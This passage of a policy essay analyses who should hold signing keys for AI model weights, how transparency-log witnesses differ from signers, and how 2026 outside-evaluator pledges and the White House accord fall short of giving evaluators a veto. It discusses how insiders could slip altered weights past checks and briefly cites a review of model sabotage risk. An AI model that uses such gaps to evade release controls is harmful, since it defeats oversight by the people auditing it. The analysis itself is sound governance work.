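All the signers except the rival would need to read the weights to recompute the digests. Vendors will be reluctant to send a terabyte of their most valuable property to five different places. An outside signer could instead bring a computer to the vendor's premises, compute the digests there, and leave the computer's storage behind. The rival could only compare two short strings that others had computed, so it would catch a mismatch but not a false report.

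Otherwise, the rival is the hardest for the vendor's executives to pressure. The auditor is probably the easiest, though it also sees the most. The members of a panel with one of each would have different weaknesses, which matters more here than finding the best candidate.

One government may have legal power over the vendor, the auditor and the foundation if all three are in the same country, which would make it the common superior from the arithmetic. If the feared loyalty is to that government, its own evaluator is the worst possible keyholder, and the agency in the example may be no better. Two outside keyholders in different countries protect better against a government's order to sign than four in the same city, though an agency that handles secret work might not be allowed to depend on a foreign signature.

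### A veto or a countersignature

An outside signer can stop a release by withholding its signature, but a log witness can't, because its job is to countersign any log that has only had entries added, even if the newest entry is an altered model.

If the agency's verifier refuses unlogged weights, a log operator could block a model by declining to publish its digest. But the digest is the only information the operator has for deciding whether to refuse, and its job is to publish what the vendor submits.

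Private Processing depends heavily on such a party. Its safeguards assume that Cloudflare, which runs the log, and Fastly do not collude with Meta. Bakos Lang and colleagues observe that both companies have contracts with Meta, not with WhatsApp's users, and that the risk to their reputations if they were discovered is ultimately what deters them from helping in an attack. Users must also trust Meta to control access to its signing keys tightly. According to heise's *Writing Help*, a separate audit by Trail of Bits reached a similar conclusion about collusion.

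Cloudflare's business depends on its reputation, which gives it a real reason not to collude, but only if an outsider could discover the collusion. Even an honest Cloudflare protects only against unlogged weights, because insiders at Meta could submit the digest of altered weights through the normal process.

Witnesses have one advantage over signers. Their work is automatic and cheap to run, so a log can have a dozen of them in as many countries, and bribing one only partly helps the group present a split view. An outside signer has to spend hours on each release and becomes a target once the vendor's launch depends on its signature. An agency could sensibly ask for many witnesses for the log and one or two outside signers who can refuse to sign the model.

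### The outside evaluators of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the leading developers promised to admit outside evaluators, who might seem able to serve as the missing keyholders. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators permanently. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and the right to publish without its editorial control. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Under Amodei's proposal, evaluators would assess whether a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine models' alignment during training.

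The terms became clearer in October, when Anthropic gave inside access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters story, explains that METR's staff have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

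Reviewers who work inside a company have a chance to notice when an executive replaces three signers in a year. This is a large change from reviewing a company's documents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for example, assessed Anthropic's case that its models posed very little risk of sabotage, working from a report that Anthropic had written and shared.

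The September pledges add detection, but none of the published terms gives an evaluator a signing key or a vote on a release. If METR found something wrong, it could publish its findings, but customers might already be running the model by then.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September, doesn't mention model signing either in its four commitments. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord is voluntary, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The board committee is the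 part most relevant to the insider problem because it is above the executives. A company could let the committee appoint the signers and approve changes to the quorum, though the accord doesn't require this.

Legislation might go further. The Decoder lists Illinois's SB 315 among the transparency bills that Anthropic has supported, which suggests that the bill requires disclosure but doesn't indicate any role in signing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for a federal law, which include testing, auditing and embedded evaluators but not control of signing keys. Amodei has also called for a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, modeled on aircraft certification. That would give an outsider a veto over the releases the agency knows about, but a group that signed altered weights in secret wouldn't apply for permission. A verifier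 that requires an outsider's signature would reject those weights even if no official had heard of them.

With fairly small changes, METR could become the outside evaluator whose signed report customers' verifiers require. Under the current terms, METR's staff use Anthropic's hardware, so they would need their own computer to compute the digests. The terms also deny them access to the model architecture, and weight files reveal a good deal of it. A program that reads the files and shows only the digests would solve this problem, provided that METR controls it.

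An evaluator with that much power would also come under more pressure. NDTV reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets, and that experts worry about the companies choosing their own evaluators. A company will bargain harder over a signature that can stop a launch than over a paragraph in a report. If it can replace the evaluator with a more agreeable one, the executive effectively regains the power to appoint signers. The agency can prevent this by listing the evaluators it accepts in its own verifier, so that a replacement's signature doesn't count until the agency has approved that evaluator.
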